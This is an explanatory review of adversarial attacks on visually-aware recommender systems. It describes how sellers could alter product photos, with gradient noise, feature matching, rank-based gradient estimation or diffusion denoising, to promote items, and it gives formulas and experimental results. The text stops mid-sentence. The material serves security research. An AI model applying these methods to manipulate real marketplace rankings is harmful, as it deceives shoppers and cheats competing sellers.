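# Adversarial product images made with generative models: attacks on image-based recommender and ranking systems

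## How does a product's photo affect its rank, and who could exploit that?

A recommender system scores items by how likely a person is predicted to buy, click or watch them, and shows the highest-scoring ones in a ranked list. Shops, second-hand marketplaces and video platforms depend on these lists because nobody can browse a catalogue of several hundred thousand items. Some recommenders compute part of an item's score from its picture. Researchers call these visually-aware recommenders and have studied them mostly on clothing, where appearance strongly influences what people buy.

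On many marketplaces, sellers supply the product photos. A dishonest seller can alter a photo so that the ranking software scores the product higher, while the product looks the same to shoppers. The first published attacks on rankers used the recommender's own neural network to compute faint noise, which was then added to the photo. In *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to produce the altered photo with a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. How much such attacks can raise a product's rank depends first on how much weight the ranker gives to the picture.

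### From photo to ranked list

A neural network called the feature extractor converts the photo into a list of numbers, the feature vector. Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AUV-Fusion*, write this step as $f_i = \Phi(v_i)$, where $v_i$ is the photo of item $i$ and $\Phi$ is the extractor. The recommender combines the vector with what it has learned about user $u$ to score the item, then sorts all the items by score and shows the user the first $k$, called the top-k list. Photos that look alike to a person usually get similar feature vectors, but the attacks rely on cases where the vectors differ.

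The classic recommender without pictures is matrix factorization. It gives every user and every item a short vector, learned from past purchases, and takes the dot product of the two as a measure of fit. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a common way to train it, draws triples of a user, an item the user took and an item the user did not take, and adjusts the vectors until the first item outscores the second. He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, added the photo to this model. Their score is

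$$\hat{x}_{u,i} = \alpha + \beta_u + \beta_i + \gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i + \theta_u^{\top}(E f_i) + \beta'^{\top} f_i$$

The first three terms are biases: a constant, the user's general level and the item's general popularity. The constant and the user bias are the same for every item a given user might see, so they don't affect the order. The product $\gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i$ is the old interaction term. In the visual term, $\theta_u$ is the user's visual taste, and the matrix $E$ compresses the 4,096 numbers from the extractor to about 20, to match the length of $\theta_u$. The last term measures how much users in general like a certain look. It doesn't depend on the individual user, so a change to the photo that increases this term raises the item's score for everybody. Some later restatements of VBPR leave this term out.

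For their extractor, He and McAuley used the output of one of the last layers of a ready-made network, which had been trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photos rather than on shopping data. Using a ready-made network is convenient for a platform, but it also means that an outsider can download the same one.

Kang, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models*, went further and trained the extractor together with the recommender. The score of their model, DVBPR, shrinks to

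$$x_{u,i} = \theta_u^{\top}\Phi(X_i)$$

where $X_i$ is the photo. The item's popularity and the interaction term are gone. Kang and colleagues dropped them because accuracy improved without them, and they judged that the remaining terms captured the same information implicitly. For a seller the consequence is plain: under DVBPR the photo is the item's entire score.

The same paper contains an early version of the idea behind generative attacks. Every step from pixels to score is differentiable, so one can search for the image that would score highest for a given user. To help designers, Kang and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (an image generator that learns by competing with a second network trained to spot fakes) on clothing photos and searched its input codes for that image. The resulting images scored substantially higher than the existing items in the catalogue. A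 seller who optimises the photo of an existing shoe uses much the same method, but must also keep the shoe the same.

Two other rankers, AlexRank and AMR, appear regularly in the attack literature. AlexRank ranks items by how close their features are to those of items the user has already bought, without learning a taste vector. AMR is VBPR trained to be more robust to attack.

### A small example

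This example uses invented numbers and a DVBPR-type ranker with only two visual dimensions and two users. Ana's taste vector is (0.8, 0.3) and Ben's is (0.1, 0.9). The seller alters the photo of one item, the target, which competes with three others.

| Item | Feature vector | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| B | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| C | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.46 | 0.23 |
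| Target, original photo | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Target, altered photo | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.79 | 0.53 |

With the original photo, the target scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.31 for Ana and ranks last of four. The altered photo raises the first feature from 0.2 to 0.8, which raises the score to 0.79 and moves the item to second place, ahead of B and C. If the shop shows only the top two items, Ana now sees it. Ben's list does not change, and the item stays second, because the feature that changed has little effect on his scores.

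The same alteration has less effect under VBPR, because a photo can raise the visual terms of an item's score but not the part that comes from its sales history. Suppose item C's long sales record adds 0.5 to its score for Ana. C then scores 0.96, and the altered item reaches only third place.

### Why new items are the weak spot

Nearly all of this research therefore concerns cold-start items, which have few or no recorded interactions. Training estimates an item's vector $\gamma_i$ from purchases, and when there are too few to do so, the visual terms determine the ranking. Platforms want this because new products would otherwise get near-random scores.

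He and McAuley measured the benefit with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks an item the user interacted with above one the user did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. They called an item cold if it had fewer than five interactions in the training data. On cold items in Amazon men's clothing, matrix factorization trained with BPR scored 0.551 and VBPR scored 0.690. On Tradesy, a site for second-hand clothes, VBPR raised the AUC from 0.524 to 0.759. The gain was smaller for phones and accessories (0.535 to 0.606), where looks matter less, and a method that used only images did better than VBPR there.

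Cold items are also the norm in these datasets. They made up around 60% of the test items in He and McAuley's Amazon data and 80% of those in their Tradesy data. The version of Amazon Men that most attack papers use has 110,636 items and 254,870 interactions, or about 2.3 per item.

*Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) also points out a practical reason why new items are vulnerable. A platform could stop sellers from changing a photo once the item has begun to collect interactions, but it has to accept a first photo for each new item. Every item starts cold, with no interactions, and on sites where people sell one-off used goods, most items stay cold.

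The attack papers define "cold" items differently, which affects how to read their results. Liu and Larson promote items that no user has ever interacted with. Ling and colleagues promote the ten items with the fewest interactions. Chen and colleagues first remove all users and items with fewer than ten interactions, then promote items with fewer than 20. These last targets are unpopular, but He and McAuley would not have called them cold. VBPR can use their interaction history, so the photo's effect must counteract the history's effect on their rank.

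### Two-stage ranking

Large platforms commonly rank products in two stages, because running their best ranker over the whole catalogue for each visitor would take too much computation. A fast first stage picks candidates, and a more accurate second stage orders them.

Liu and Larson copied this arrangement. Their first stage is plain BPR, which uses only interaction data and picks 1,000 candidates for each user. They add one ordinary test item (one the user interacted with but that was held out of training) and one cold item. A visually-aware ranker then sorts all 1,002 items, ignoring the first-stage order. They run this ranker once with the cold item's original photo and once with the altered one. Ling and colleagues also use a BPR shortlist followed by a visual ranker.

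The experiment assumes that a cold item, one with no interactions, reaches the second stage. A first stage that uses only interactions would hardly ever select such an item, so the experimenters put it in the second stage themselves. They justify this by noting that real platforms reserve some places for new items so that these can collect their first clicks. On a platform that reserves no such places and doesn't use images in its first stage, a doctored photo would rarely, if ever, reach the second stage.

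Once in the candidate set, though, the item faces strong competition, because the first stage chose the other candidates to suit this user. A random ranking would put one item out of 1,002 in the top five about 0.5% of the time. On Amazon Men, Liu and Larson's cold items with unmanipulated photos reached the top five for only 0.10% to 0.17% of users, depending on the ranker.

Chen and colleagues rank every item in the catalogue instead of a shortlist. They warn that their exposure figures look low next to those from studies that rank an item against, say, 100 random others, where chance alone would put it in the top five about 5% of the time. Their filtered catalogues have only 1,480 and 1,009 items, so each item faces a similar number of competitors as in Liu and Larson's study, but the quality of those competitors differs. Exposure figures from different papers are therefore comparable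 only if the candidates are the same.

### Measuring exposure

The main measure of success is the hit rate of the target item. With $U$ the set of users and $R_u^{(k)}$ the top-k list of user $u$,

$$\mathrm{HR}_i@k = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{1}\left[\,i \in R_u^{(k)}\right]$$

This is the share of users whose top-k list contains item $i$. Papers usually average it over all target items and report the change the attack produces. In the example above, the target's HR@2 rises from 0.5 (Ben only) to 1.0.

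The exposure rate, ER@k, is nearly the same metric. *PipAttack* (2021), a study of attacks on recommenders that train on users' devices, defines it as the fraction of users whose $k$ recommended items include the target. *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (2022) instead divides by the number of users who have not interacted with the target, because its recommender never shows people items they have already interacted with. The two definitions give the same number for an item with no interactions.

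Depending on the paper, a high hit rate (HR@k) can mean either a successful attack or an accurate recommender. In ordinary recommender research, HR@k measures accuracy. The experimenter hides one item that the user chose and checks whether the recommender ranks it in the top $k$. *PipAttack* uses HR@k in this sense and measures the attack with ER@k.

Prediction shift looks at scores instead of ranks. It is the average change in the item's score over all users:

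$$\Delta p_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\left(p'_{u,i} - p_{u,i}\right)$$

where $p'$ is the score after the attack. For Ana and Ben it is (0.48 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.27, although only Ana's list changed. Scores have no common unit, so one can compare shifts only within the same recommender and the same data. Even the sign is unreliable. In one of Liu and Larson's experiments, with VBPR on Tradesy, the average score of the attacked items fell by 0.79 while their HR@5 rose from 0.0022 to 0.0783. Only the scores of users near the threshold decide who sees an item, and the average covers everyone else as well.

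A different question is whether the attack spoils the recommendations for everybody else. Chen and colleagues answer it with NDCG@k, the normalized discounted cumulative gain, which gives credit for relevant items and more credit the higher they stand. In general it is a sum of relevance values, each divided by the logarithm of the position, as a fraction of the sum for a perfect ordering. With a single held-out item per user it reduces to

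$$\mathrm{NDCG}@k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} & \text{if } r \le k \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is that item's rank, and one then averages over users. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and fifth place 0.39. If NDCG barely moves after an attack, customers and other sellers have little reason to notice anything. Liu and Larson treat this as a matter of availability (does the system remain useful?) and keep it apart from integrity (did the cheat get a better place?). They measure both with hit rates, one for ordinary items and one for attacked items.

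Small rises in the metrics used in this literature can put an item in front of many more people. Amazon Men has 34,244 users, so a rise of 0.01 in HR@5 puts an item into the top five of about 340 more people. Unmanipulated cold items in Liu and Larson's test reached roughly 34 to 58 users' top fives, so an extra 340 is a large improvement for a seller with one new shoe. On a platform with 50 million users, the same rise would add half a million. None of these metrics measures clicks or sales.

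### The attacker

In all this work, the attacker is a seller who wants one item to rank higher and controls its photo, but cannot change the ranking software or the purchase records. Liu and Larson assume that only one item is attacked at a time, because this is least likely to attract attention. Shilling attacks instead corrupt the interaction data with fake user profiles, which costs more and leaves unusual patterns of behaviour that the platform can find.

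The altered photo is an adversarial example: an input that somebody has deliberately designed to make a machine-learning system go wrong. The idea comes from image classification, where a slightly changed photo of one thing receives the label of another. A ranker can go wrong without any false label. The shoe remains a shoe to the software as well, and only its position changes. Ling and colleagues write the seller's aim as a trade-off,

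$$\max \; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\mathrm{HR}_i@k \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} D\left(v_i^{\text{attack}}, v_i\right)$$

where $I$ is the set of target items, $D$ measures how different the altered photo looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much the seller cares about the difference. Any seller who hires a better photographer is pursuing the first half of this formula, and nobody objects. The second half is what makes it an attack, because the higher rank then reflects nothing that a shopper could see in the picture. It follows that the harm may lie less in irrelevant recommendations than in unfair competition, as Liu and Larson suggest: people may well like the promoted shoe, but some other seller's shoe has lost the place.

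What a seller can achieve depends on how much they know about the model. An attack is white-box if the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, and black-box otherwise. Liu and Larson distinguish three levels of knowledge.

At the highest level, the attacker has every customer's trained user embedding, the taste vector $\theta_u$. The attacker can then compute how a change to the photo affects all users at once and choose the change that helps the product most. This requires an insider at the platform. Liu and Larson call the scenario not particularly realistic and include it as an upper bound on the damage.

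At the middle level, which Chen and colleagues assume, the attacker knows the feature extractor but not the users' taste vectors. The attacker instead picks a reference item (Liu and Larson say "hook item"), a product that visibly sells well and whose features must therefore suit many customers. It then alters its own product's photo until the features resemble those of the reference item. Sales trends or advertising are enough to find a reference item. Knowing the extractor is a stronger requirement, but it is plausible wherever a platform uses a public pre-trained network, as VBPR does. It is less plausible for DVBPR, where the platform trains the extractor itself.

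At the lowest level, the attacker knows the market but not the users or the extractor. Liu and Larson's attacker then visibly adds the reference item to the picture, for example by showing the shoes next to a popular pair of jeans. This looks like ordinary styling, but the photo doesn't strictly count as unchanged because shoppers can see the jeans.

These labels need checking in each paper. Ling and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box, meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the extractor, including its architecture and parameters. Yet in their main experiments the attacker can read the purchase histories of 10% of users, about 3,400 people on Amazon Men, and see the photos of the items they bought. An ordinary seller sees little beyond their own shop's orders, so these histories may be harder for them to obtain than the extractor. Ling and colleagues also test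 a version that uses no histories from the attacked platform, in which they train the attack on one site's data and try it on the other's.

### Diffusion models in brief

An attacker who knows the extractor can tell which way to move the features, but still needs a way to make a realistic photo that has them. The generative attacks use a diffusion model for this. Diffusion models learn to remove noise that has been added to data, and Wei and Fang (2025) survey the basics in *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems*.

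The forward process turns a clean image $x_0$ into noise over $T$ steps. No learning takes place here, and one can jump straight to any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of the same size as the image. A fixed schedule $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ sets how much noise each step adds, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of the factors $(1-\beta_s)$ up to step $t$. In the original design, $\beta$ grows from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The image and the noise have about equal weight at step 250 (0.72 and 0.69), and the image's weight is below 0.01 at step 1,000.

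The learned part is the way back. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Training takes a clean image, picks a random step, adds noise by the formula above, and reduces the squared error

$$\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right\rVert^2$$

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. The standard procedure also adds a small amount of fresh noise each time, so two runs from the same starting point produce different pictures. Chen and colleagues note that this variation is a problem for a seller, whose picture has to show a specific product.

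Denoising diffusion implicit models, or DDIM, offer a way to remove the chance element. From the predicted noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ one first estimates the clean image, and then steps back to the next lower noise level using the same $\hat{\epsilon}$, with no fresh noise:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\hat{\epsilon}$$

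The same starting point now always leads to the same picture, so an attacker who changes something along the way and gets a different photo knows the change caused it. DDIM also needs far fewer steps; Ling and colleagues use 50. If the noising stops partway, while $x_t$ still contains a coarse version of the photo, denoising produces something close to the original product.

Running all this on full-size images takes a lot of computation, which latent diffusion reduces. An encoder first compresses the image into a much smaller code, the noising and denoising are done on this code, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Developers train the encoder and decoder together beforehand. In the attack of Ling and colleagues, the code has 4 × 28 × 28 = 3,136 numbers. At the usual eightfold reduction in each direction, it represents a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers.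 Changing one number in the code therefore alters a whole patch of pixels, which the decoder renders with textures and shading learned from real photos. The compression also loses some fine detail, so a photo that has passed through the encoder and decoder differs slightly from the original even when nobody has attacked it.

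## How do gradient attacks on pixels push an item up the list?

Before anyone used diffusion models to alter product photos, attackers edited the pixels directly, using the gradients that are also used to train neural networks. In training, the gradient measures how the output would change if each weight of the network changed slightly, and the developer adjusts the weights accordingly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for each pixel of the photo, and changes the pixels slightly, which adds faint noise to the whole picture. The attacker's main choice is which output to change, and the earliest attack on product photos targeted the category label.

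### Changing the category

The feature extractor in a visually-aware recommender is usually an image classifier, so besides a feature vector it can also output a category such as "sock" or "running shoe". Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020), in *TAaMR*, took photos from a category that the recommender seldom shows, such as socks, and altered them until the classifier labelled them as a category that it shows often, such as running shoes. The code that Di Noia and colleagues released first runs the recommender on clean photos, so that the attacker can pick the two categories from the resulting lists. It then alters the photos, extracts new features and runs the recommender again. In the notation of *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), the altered photo $x^*$ solves

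$$\min_{d \le \epsilon} \; d(x, x^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x^*) = t$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $t$ is the popular category, $d$ measures the change to the photo and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed.

Di Noia and colleagues used two standard methods to find such a photo. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x^* = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, t)\right)$$

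$L$ is the classifier's loss for category $t$, which is low when the classifier assigns $t$ a high probability. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every colour value moves up or down by $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 4 on the usual 0 to 255 scale and a colour value is 120. If raising that value would lower the loss, it becomes 124. One such change has almost no effect, but FGSM changes every colour value in the photo at once, each in the direction that should lower the loss.

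Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps of size $\alpha$, starting from a little random noise:

$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k, t)\right)\right)$$

The clipping keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can adjust its direction where FGSM's single step overshoots, and it usually fools the classifier more often.

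Fooling the classifier doesn't guarantee a better rank, though. The label comes from the network's final layer, which weighs the features to decide between categories. The recommender takes the features from just before that layer and weighs them by customers' tastes instead. Many feature vectors get the label "running shoe", but only some of them would score well with people who buy running shoes.

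The same group measured how loose the connection is. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, altered the photos of all sandals in Amazon Men towards "running shoe", a category that appeared in the top 50 more than four times as often. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the extractor and a view of all recommendation lists. Besides FGSM and PGD they tried the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest change that flips the label. These are their results for VBPR with an ordinary, undefended extractor:

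| Attack | Photos misclassified | Mean squared change in features | Sandals in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.64 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 65% | 0.014 | 0.57 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 87% | 0.036 | 0.61 |
| C&W | 89% | 0.021 | 0.60 |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 97% | 0.037 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 100% | 0.135 | 1.57 |

(The last column is the "category hit ratio". The paper defines it as a share of the list, but the values exceed 1 and grow with the length of the list, so they look more like the average number of sandals per list.)

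FGSM at ε = 8 fooled the classifier on 87% of the photos, but sandals appeared slightly less often than before. Anelli and colleagues concluded that success against the classifier doesn't predict the effect on recommendations, and that the size of the change in features predicts it better. C&W fits this pattern, since it stops as soon as the label flips and so changes the features little. But FGSM at ε = 8 and PGD at ε = 4 changed the features by almost the same amount, and only PGD moved the sandals up, so the direction of the change must matter too.

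Liu and Larson repeated the category attack on cold items, altering their images so that AlexNet, an early image classifier, would place them in each site's most popular category. They tried two methods on three rankers and two datasets, and the items' hit rate fell in seven of the twelve combinations. The largest gain in hit rate was 0.0183, for FGSM against VBPR on Tradesy.

### Attacking the ranking itself

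Liu and Larson's own attacks skip the label. Their insider attack, INSA, looks for the noise $\delta$ that most increases the preference of all users for the target item $i$, whose photo is $X_i$. Since the three rankers compute preference differently, the objective differs as well:

$$\text{AlexRank:} \quad \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_{u \in U} \sum_{j \in I_u^+} \frac{-\lVert \Phi(X_i + \delta) - \Phi(X_j) \rVert^2}{|I_u^+|}$$

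$$\text{VBPR:} \quad \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_{u \in U} \theta_u^{\top} E\,\Phi(X_i + \delta)$$

$$\text{DVBPR:} \quad \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_{u \in U} \exp\left(\theta_u^{\top} \Phi(X_i + \delta)\right)$$

$I_u^+$ is the set of items that user $u$ has interacted with, so the AlexRank version moves the photo's features closer to those of everybody's past purchases. The other two versions need the taste vectors $\theta_u$, which only an insider has.

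In the VBPR version, the attacker can add up the users' taste vectors first, so the attack in effect targets a single average customer, and a user who would never see the item counts as much as one who nearly does. The exponential in the DVBPR version gives a user whose score is 3 points higher about 20 times as much weight. The attack then concentrates on users who already like the item, who are the most likely to have it enter their top five.

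The expert attack, EXPA, needs the extractor but no user data. It moves the item's features towards those of the reference item:

$$\arg\min_{\delta} \lVert \Phi(X_i + \delta) - \Phi(X_{\text{ref}}) \rVert_2$$

Computer-vision researchers already had this method of matching features. The new part was choosing a best-selling product as the target. That product doesn't have to be among a given user's candidates, because it only marks a place in feature space where popular items lie.

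Both attacks bound the noise by its $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single colour value, so that $\max_p |\delta_p| \le \epsilon$. The search repeats three operations. It computes $\delta$ from the gradient, clips every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and clips the altered photo to the valid range from 0 to 1, because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. (Read literally, the printed algorithm clips each round's change separately, which would let the total grow past $\epsilon$. The stated maximum only makes sense if it applies to the total.) At the end the attack rounds every value to one of the 256 levels that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store:

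$$x' \leftarrow \frac{\mathrm{round}(255\,x')}{255}$$

Without this step, the experiment would test a picture that nobody could upload, since part of the noise can be finer than one level. Anelli and colleagues saved their pictures without lossy compression because JPEG can weaken the noise.

In the semantic attack, c-SEMA, the attacker shrinks the photo of the reference item, pastes it to the right of the product and adds a line of text such as "match your jeans". This requires no formula or gradients. Liu and Larson also describe a more natural version, in which a person wears both items, but they made only an example because staging 1,000 such photos would have taken too long.

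### How far the items rose

Liu and Larson drew 1,000 cold items at random from each of two datasets, Amazon Men and Tradesy, and kept them out of training. They then ran each item through their two-stage test against 1,000 candidates per user. The reference items were the products with the most interactions in each dataset, a pair of Levi's 501 jeans for Amazon Men and a grey coat for Tradesy. The noise bound $\epsilon$ was 32. INSA took about two hours for 1,000 photos on one graphics card. The table gives the average HR@5.

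| | AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon Men** | | | |
| Original photo | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |
| INSA | 0.8296 | 0.2678 | 0.7211 |
| EXPA | 0.0036 | 0.0150 | 0.0646 |
| c-SEMA | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.0181 |
| **Tradesy** | | | |
| Original photo | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| INSA | 0.9399 | 0.0783 | 0.2711 |
| EXPA | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0384 |
| c-SEMA | 0.0000 | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |

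Averaged over the three rankers on Amazon Men, INSA raised the number of users who had a given item in their top five from about 35 to more than 20,000. (The paper gives the figure of 35, but its table implies about 43.) An insider could therefore get a product that nobody has ever bought into the top five of most customers by changing only its picture.

EXPA had a much smaller effect. On Amazon Men it put the average item into the top five of about 120 users under AlexRank, 510 under VBPR and 2,200 under DVBPR. The DVBPR figure is 6.5% of all users, which is still large given that DVBPR placed a user's own held-out purchase in the top five only 2% of the time. c-SEMA reached about 620 users under DVBPR, a large number for an attack that needs only a picture editor, but it barely moved the items under the other two rankers.

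On Tradesy, EXPA and c-SEMA both lowered the hit rate under AlexRank, and c-SEMA halved it under DVBPR. Liu and Larson attribute this to the grey coat, which itself had a low HR@5. An item that copies the coat's features is unlikely to rank much higher than the coat. More people had interacted with the coat than with any other product on the site, so they presumably liked something about it that the visual scores did not capture. This makes it hard for a seller to choose an item to copy, because sellers can see sales but not visual scores. The effect also depends on the ranker, since EXPA with the same coat raised the hit rate under DVBPR from 0.0011 to 0.0384. Under VBPR on Tradesy, the cruder category attack with FGSM gained seven times as much as EXPA.

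INSA caused the drop in average score under VBPR on Tradesy mentioned earlier. This is puzzling because this version of INSA is designed to maximise the average score, and Liu and Larson don't explain why it fell.

Rankers with shorter taste vectors were also easier to attack. The main tests used vectors of length 100, whereas the original VBPR used about 20, so a platform that keeps its vectors short to save storage may be more exposed than the table suggests. The attacks did little damage to ordinary items. EXPA and c-SEMA changed their hit rate by at most 0.0014, while INSA lowered it more, from 0.0187 to 0.0140 in the worst case on Amazon Men.

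### Estimating the gradient from outside

EXPA relies on a guess that customers will like whatever resembles the reference item. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021), the attacker instead measures how changes to the photo affect the item's rank. The attacker knows the extractor, a public pre-trained network, but nothing about the rest of the recommender, and uses these measurements to work out the missing part.

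The method splits the gradient in two. With $s$ the item's score, $f$ its feature vector and $p$ its photo, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_p s = J^{\top} g$$

Here $J$ holds the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel, and $g$ the rate at which the score changes with each feature. The attacker can compute $J$ exactly, since it involves only the extractor. To estimate $g$, the attacker makes a number of slightly different copies of the photo, computes their feature vectors at home, uploads the copies one after another and notes the score that each receives. If $\Delta F$ holds the differences in features and $\Delta s$ the differences in score, the unknown $g$ satisfies

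$$\Delta F \, g = \Delta s$$

The extractor in this study produces 2,048 features, so an exact solution takes 2,048 uploaded copies. Cohen and colleagues used far fewer and chose the solution with the smallest norm among the many that fit. This worked better. With all 2,048 copies, the attack failed because the exact solution overfitted those copies.

Shops rarely show scores, but they do show an order. If the $k$-th copy lands at rank $r_k$ in a catalogue of $N$ items, the attacker simply sets $s_k = 1 - r_k/N$. This is crude, but the copies differ so little that their scores lie in a narrow range, where a straight line is a fair approximation. Any error in the scale drops out, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient when it updates the photo:

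$$p^{t+1} = p^t + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_p s(p^t)\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of one step, at most one brightness level out of 255, and the attack takes up to 20 steps.

In the main test, Cohen and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of a user and an item, and attacked each pair separately. With 32 copies per step and 20 steps, the rank-based attack on a catalogue of 455,412 clothing items put the item into that user's top 20 in 53% of cases under VBPR, compared with 91% for an attacker who knew the whole model. For electronics the figures were 27% and 60%. Images raised the AUC for electronics only from 0.83 to 0.85, so a shop can be vulnerable to attack through photos that barely improve its recommendations. These percentages aren't comparable with Liu and Larson's hit rates, because each photo here had to raise the item's rank for only one user.

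As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues also replaced the item's photo with that of the most popular item in its category. This gives the item exactly the popular item's features, which is the best EXPA could achieve with that reference. The items rose by thousands of places on average but still almost never reached the top 20, so looking like a popular item is apparently not enough in a catalogue of this size.

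The attack needs 32 × 20 = 640 photo changes for one item. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of queries that black-box attacks on classifiers typically need, but the shop's system has to process each change before the attacker can read the new rank. On a site that updates its rankings once an hour, the attack would take nearly four weeks. The attacker can make fewer changes by using fewer copies per step, but this takes more steps and adds more noise to the photo. To reach a hit rate of about 0.5, 64 copies per step need 8 steps and 512 changes, while 16 copies need 15 steps and 240 changes.

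A more basic objection is that the attack needs surrogate users, which are accounts the attacker sets up to see the rankings. To target a particular customer, the attacker must know that person's purchase history and build an account that matches it. The 53% comes from this version. To reach the general public, Cohen and colleagues created 200 accounts with one random item each. Raising the item's score for each account in turn failed because it often lowered the score for others, so they concentrated on the accounts that already ranked the item fairly high. If the shop shows only the top 1% of its ranking, the target item usually doesn't appear, and the attacker needs two more accounts to make it appear. Under that restriction, the attack on the general public reached about 1.6% of users.

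Attacking photos is appealing partly because it avoids the fake profiles of a shilling attack, but this method brings some of them back. The attacker needs far fewer, because he uses them to read the rankings rather than to distort the training data. Each profile still needs a believable history, though, and a platform that looks for fake accounts could detect them.

### Visible noise and the need for the extractor

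A bound of 32 lets each colour value change by up to an eighth of the full range, and at that strength people can see the noise. Liu and Larson chose it because, they argued, large platforms can't inspect every photo by hand. They also tested weaker noise on 100 of the items and concluded that a successful attack mostly doesn't need strong noise. For INSA, that holds under AlexRank and VBPR, where a bound of 4 gave hit rates of 0.79 and 0.29 on Amazon Men. Under DVBPR, the same bound gave only 0.005, compared with 0.70 at 32. EXPA, the version an outsider could attempt, also depended on strong noise. Under VBPR, its hit rate was 0.0008 at a bound of 4, lower than for the unaltered photos, and 0.0167 at 32.

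Noise is easier to see in product photos because so many have a plain white background. Cohen and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because an unnatural texture appeared in the background after that. By then the structural similarity index, a standard measure that gives 1 for identical pictures, had dropped to 0.942. In 2025, Ling and colleagues judged that the image quality of the earlier attacks still needed substantial improvement. c-SEMA adds no noise, but it has to show the shopper a second product.

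All the gradient attacks also need the extractor, or one very much like it. Liu and Larson suggest that their category attack had little effect on DVBPR because AlexNet, the network they used to compute the noise, differs too much from DVBPR's own. FGSM on Amazon Men was an exception, with a gain of 0.0070. EXPA's best results also depended on access to the extractor. It reached 6.5% of users under DVBPR, with noise computed on the extractor that the platform trains itself and has no reason to publish. Under VBPR, where an outsider could plausibly download the extractor, EXPA reached 1.5%.

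## How can a diffusion model hide a ranking signal in a photo?

The gradient attacks that an outsider could attempt needed noise strong enough for people to see. Chen and colleagues developed Item Promotion by Diffusion Generated Images (IPDGI), which, like EXPA, moves an item's features towards those of a popular product, but adds the noise differently. IPDGI adds the attacker's noise and ordinary random noise to the photo, then has a diffusion model denoise the result. Chen and colleagues argue that the model removes the visible distortion but preserves the part of the noise that raises the item's rank.

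It isn't obvious why a model that removes noise would spare the attacker's noise. The paper's formulas also give a reason for doubt, because very little of that noise seems to enter the photo under the default settings.

### The attack step by step

IPDGI first picks a reference item for each target item to imitate, whereas Liu and Larson made every item in Amazon Men imitate the same pair of jeans. It runs k-means on the feature vectors of the catalogue photos, which sorts them into $k$ groups so that each vector lies closest to the average of its own group. The reference is the item with the most interactions in the target's group, so a shampoo bottle might imitate a best-selling bottle instead of a hairbrush. The two photos then start with similar features, so a weaker change should be enough to match them. However, some groups may contain no popular item, in which case the seller would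 copy a product that also sells poorly.

Next, the attack computes the perturbation $\eta$ with the same objective as EXPA, minimising the distance between the features of the altered target photo, $\Phi(x_0 + \eta)$, and those of the reference photo. It starts from random values and runs for 30 rounds by default, whereas Chen and colleagues ran Liu and Larson's attack for 5,000. After each round, it rescales $\eta$ to fit a limit, 16 by default. The limit is presumably in brightness levels out of 255, like Liu and Larson's limit of 32.

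EXPA would now upload $x_0 + \eta$. IPDGI sets that picture aside and keeps only $\eta$. It draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, adds $\eta$ to it, and puts the sum into the noising formula:

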